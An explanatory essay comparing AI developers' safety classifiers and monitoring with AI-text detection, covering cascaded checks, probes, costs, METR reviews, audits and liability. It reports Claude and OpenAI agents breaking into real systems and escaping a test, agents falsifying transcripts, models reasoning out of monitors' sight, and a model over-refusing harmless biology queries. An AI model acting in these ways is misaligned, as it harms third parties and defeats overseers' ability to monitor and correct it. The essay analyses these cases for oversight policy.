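A developer notices false alarms quickly, because a biologist whose harmless question Claude refuses can take it to a rival's chatbot. Each check also uses computing power that could have served customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who lists the company's strong biological safeguards among safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei was answering a critic and had reason to emphasise the company's sacrifices, but a strict biology filter probably does lose customers.

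When a classifier misses something dangerous, most of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the developer. If a user learns to make a pathogen, or an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the developer may suffer bad publicity or a lawsuit, but it will bear only a small part of the harm.

### One harmful conversation in 100,000

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a day, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Reviewing that day's flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. At a university where a fifth of essays are AI-made, a detector with the same error rates would be right about more than 99% of its flags.

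A developer can run a slower, more accurate check on only the flagged conversations. Suppose this check recognises 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags are now correct, and reading them takes under 16 hours. The slower check misses four or five harmful conversations that the first check had caught. It also never receives the conversations that the first check let through, as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, points out.

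The developer can catch more harmful conversations by lowering the first check's threshold, because a false alarm there only sends the conversation to a second check that uses more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that sends about 10% of traffic to the second check. In the example, that would be a million conversations, so to keep final false alarms at 100, the second check could wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 of them.

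Running the cheap check on every conversation and the expensive check on only a tenth of them is still much cheaper than running the expensive check on all of them. In the Anthropic system, the expensive check costs about three times as much per conversation as the cheap one. If the cheap check costs 1 unit, using both costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per conversation, compared with 3 for the expensive check alone.

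Fewer false alarms also give the developer a stronger financial reason to screen at all. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs it $1 in lost custom, and each harmful conversation that gets through does $10,000 of damage on average, of which the developer bears 1%. These figures are invented:

| | Damage prevented | Developer's share of that | Developer's loss from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | $900,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
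| Cheap check, then expensive check | $855,000 | $8,550 | $100 |

A developer that counted only its own costs would not run the cheap check alone, even though that check prevents $900,000 of damage. Adding the expensive check makes screening pay for itself as long as the computing costs less than about $8,450. Better technology can therefore narrow the gap between the developer's interests and everyone else's.

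After three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic used a two-stage search to look for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the three known incidents, a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in the meantime, and no others as serious. That is one incident in about 120 million transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents of a different kind the search would miss.

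### What screening costs today

The best public figures come from Anthropic's classifiers for conversations about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what Claude may discuss. *Exstill* reports that with the 2025 version running, 4.4% of 10,000 artificial attempts to extract forbidden information succeeded, down from 86% without it. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run Claude rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases the computing estimate on 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges.

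In a trial of the 2026 version on live traffic, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, which means 5,000 refusals per 10 million queries instead of 38,000. *Exstill* puts the extra computing at about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that people paid to attack the system spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a method that worked on all eight test questions. All of these figures come from the company that sells Claude, but they show large reductions in both refusals and extra computing within a year.

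An average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users, just as a detector's average can hide its effect on non-native writers. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxin sequences it refused to assess | Harmless sequences it refused to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
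| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Researchers who work with such sequences could find Sonnet 5 nearly useless, even if most customers never notice a refusal. The trade-off differs between models, though. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences.

Monitoring agents may cost more than screening conversations, because an agent can work for hours and take thousands of steps. OpenAI now monitors all work in which customers' Astra models use tools, and *Exstill* cites the company's statement that this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure it faces to reduce the monitoring.

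### What the developer can see

A developer can look inside the model while it writes, whereas a professor has only the finished essay. As Claude generates each word, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by weights learned from harmful and harmless examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. While training the probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over several consecutive tokens so that a single odd word would not make an answer look harmful.

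They then used a probe alone for the check that needed little computing, and combined it with a separate classifier for the check that needed more. The probe and classifier detected partly different things, so they worked better together than either alone. The resulting system needed less than a fortieth of the computing of Anthropic's earlier design, in which a single large classifier read everything.

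The developer also sees an account's history, so evidence accumulates across conversations as it does across texts by one author. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning serious misuse, and such users ask a certain type of question three times as often as everyone else. One such question raises the probability that a user is planning misuse to only about 3 in 100,000. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to 37%. Real questions are less independent, so they provide weaker evidence. A toxicologist, for example, might ask ten of them in a morning. Someone planning misuse can also spread the questions over several accounts.

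Developers also largely avoid the detection dilemma because, unlike detector vendors, they have no reason to sell access to their classifiers. Someone testing a classifier sees only whether the chatbot answers, and the developer has a record of each attempt and can close the account.

A developer can pay people to look for what its classifiers miss before anyone exploits it. Anthropic offers rewards for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, and has built an automated system to do the same work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison of the two between April and September 2026. In October the company declared, on its own assessment, that the automated system had met the goal the company had set, which was to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in the reward programme.

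These advantages depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any classifier, and the developer won't see what they ask it.

### How well the monitoring works

The most informative outside judgement comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' safety measures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a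 higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the three researchers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public is in a similar position to a university that has only a vendor's advertised accuracy, except that the public can't run its own test. The researchers' review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not measure how often the monitors miss something.

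Several known failures happened because no monitor was checking the relevant activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

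Anthropic has had similar gaps. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which Claude also had internet access, so the company did not discover a January incident until August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, notes that the company also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company's risk report has a section on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

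An accuracy test would not reveal such gaps, because it measures only how well a classifier does on the items it receives. The incentive to close them is also weaker here, because a developer saves computing and engineering time by leaving some of its agents unmonitored, and customers have no way of noticing.

### Where the comparison with content detection fails

A flag often has milder consequences in a chatbot than in a classroom. The developer can refuse a single request, ask the user for more information or have a person look at the conversation, and the user can rephrase a harmless question. A developer can therefore flag conversations on much weaker evidence than a university needs to accuse a student. It needs stronger evidence if it closes accounts or reports users to the police.

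The second check also has more evidence to examine. A finished essay may contain no evidence of who wrote it, however closely the professor reads it, but a harmful answer usually contains the harmful information, so a more careful reader can often recognise it. The main exception is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons, where the same answer may be harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's.

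Unlike an essay, an agent may interfere with the evidence used to monitor it. Henry reports that METR found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July break-in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the break-ins by Claude partly to lax security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Nobody needs to pay for that kind of evasion, so making it more expensive, as vendors hope to do with humanizers, won't prevent it.

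Progress in AI has made general-purpose models better at recognising chatbot prose, but it may make agents harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, which many monitors read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

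Monitors that read activations could help, and Anthropic already runs some built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic still has to rely mainly on other safeguards, some of which may weaken as models improve.

### Evaluators, audits and liability

Outside evaluators can look for gaps that customers never see, but developers have controlled the terms of these reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

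Since mid-October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), but it can still withhold the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers must take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

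Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR's published judgements suggest that close access hasn't silenced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a company that expected a bad result could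 have declined.

A law can remove that choice. On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and the law is the first of its kind in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe, but an audit of safety practices cannot prove that.

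An auditor could still compare the list of all running agents with the list of monitored ones, which would expose gaps like those Anthropic and OpenAI had. It could also plant harmful test conversations in ordinary traffic. If the monitor caught 90 of 100, its true detection rate for such conversations would probably be about 84% to 96%. The auditor would learn little about how well the monitor catches kinds of misuse it hadn't thought to test, and an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have some reason to set easy tests.

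Incident-reporting laws make some classifier misses costly for the developer. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, notes that Illinois modelled its law on bills in California and New York. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation of the New York law can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

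A developer can report only what it has noticed. A 72-hour deadline would not have revealed the January break-in before August, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Reporting rules can discourage monitoring, since a company that looks less carefully finds fewer incidents to report. They work better alongside audits, which can penalise a developer for not monitoring.

Liability would give developers a reason to run checks. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for 10% of the damage instead of 1%, the cheap check would save it $90,000 instead of $9,000, far more than the $10,000 it loses from false alarms. But AI developers who had to pay for misses would lower their thresholds, so Claude would refuse to answer more biologists. Detector vendors would raise their thresholds if they had to pay for false accusations.

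Victims would also have to show that a particular conversation contributed to the harm, and the developer holds most of the records. Even if they succeed, a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore better at preventing a break-in at one company than at preventing a pandemic, which could cause damage worth many times more than any AI developer.
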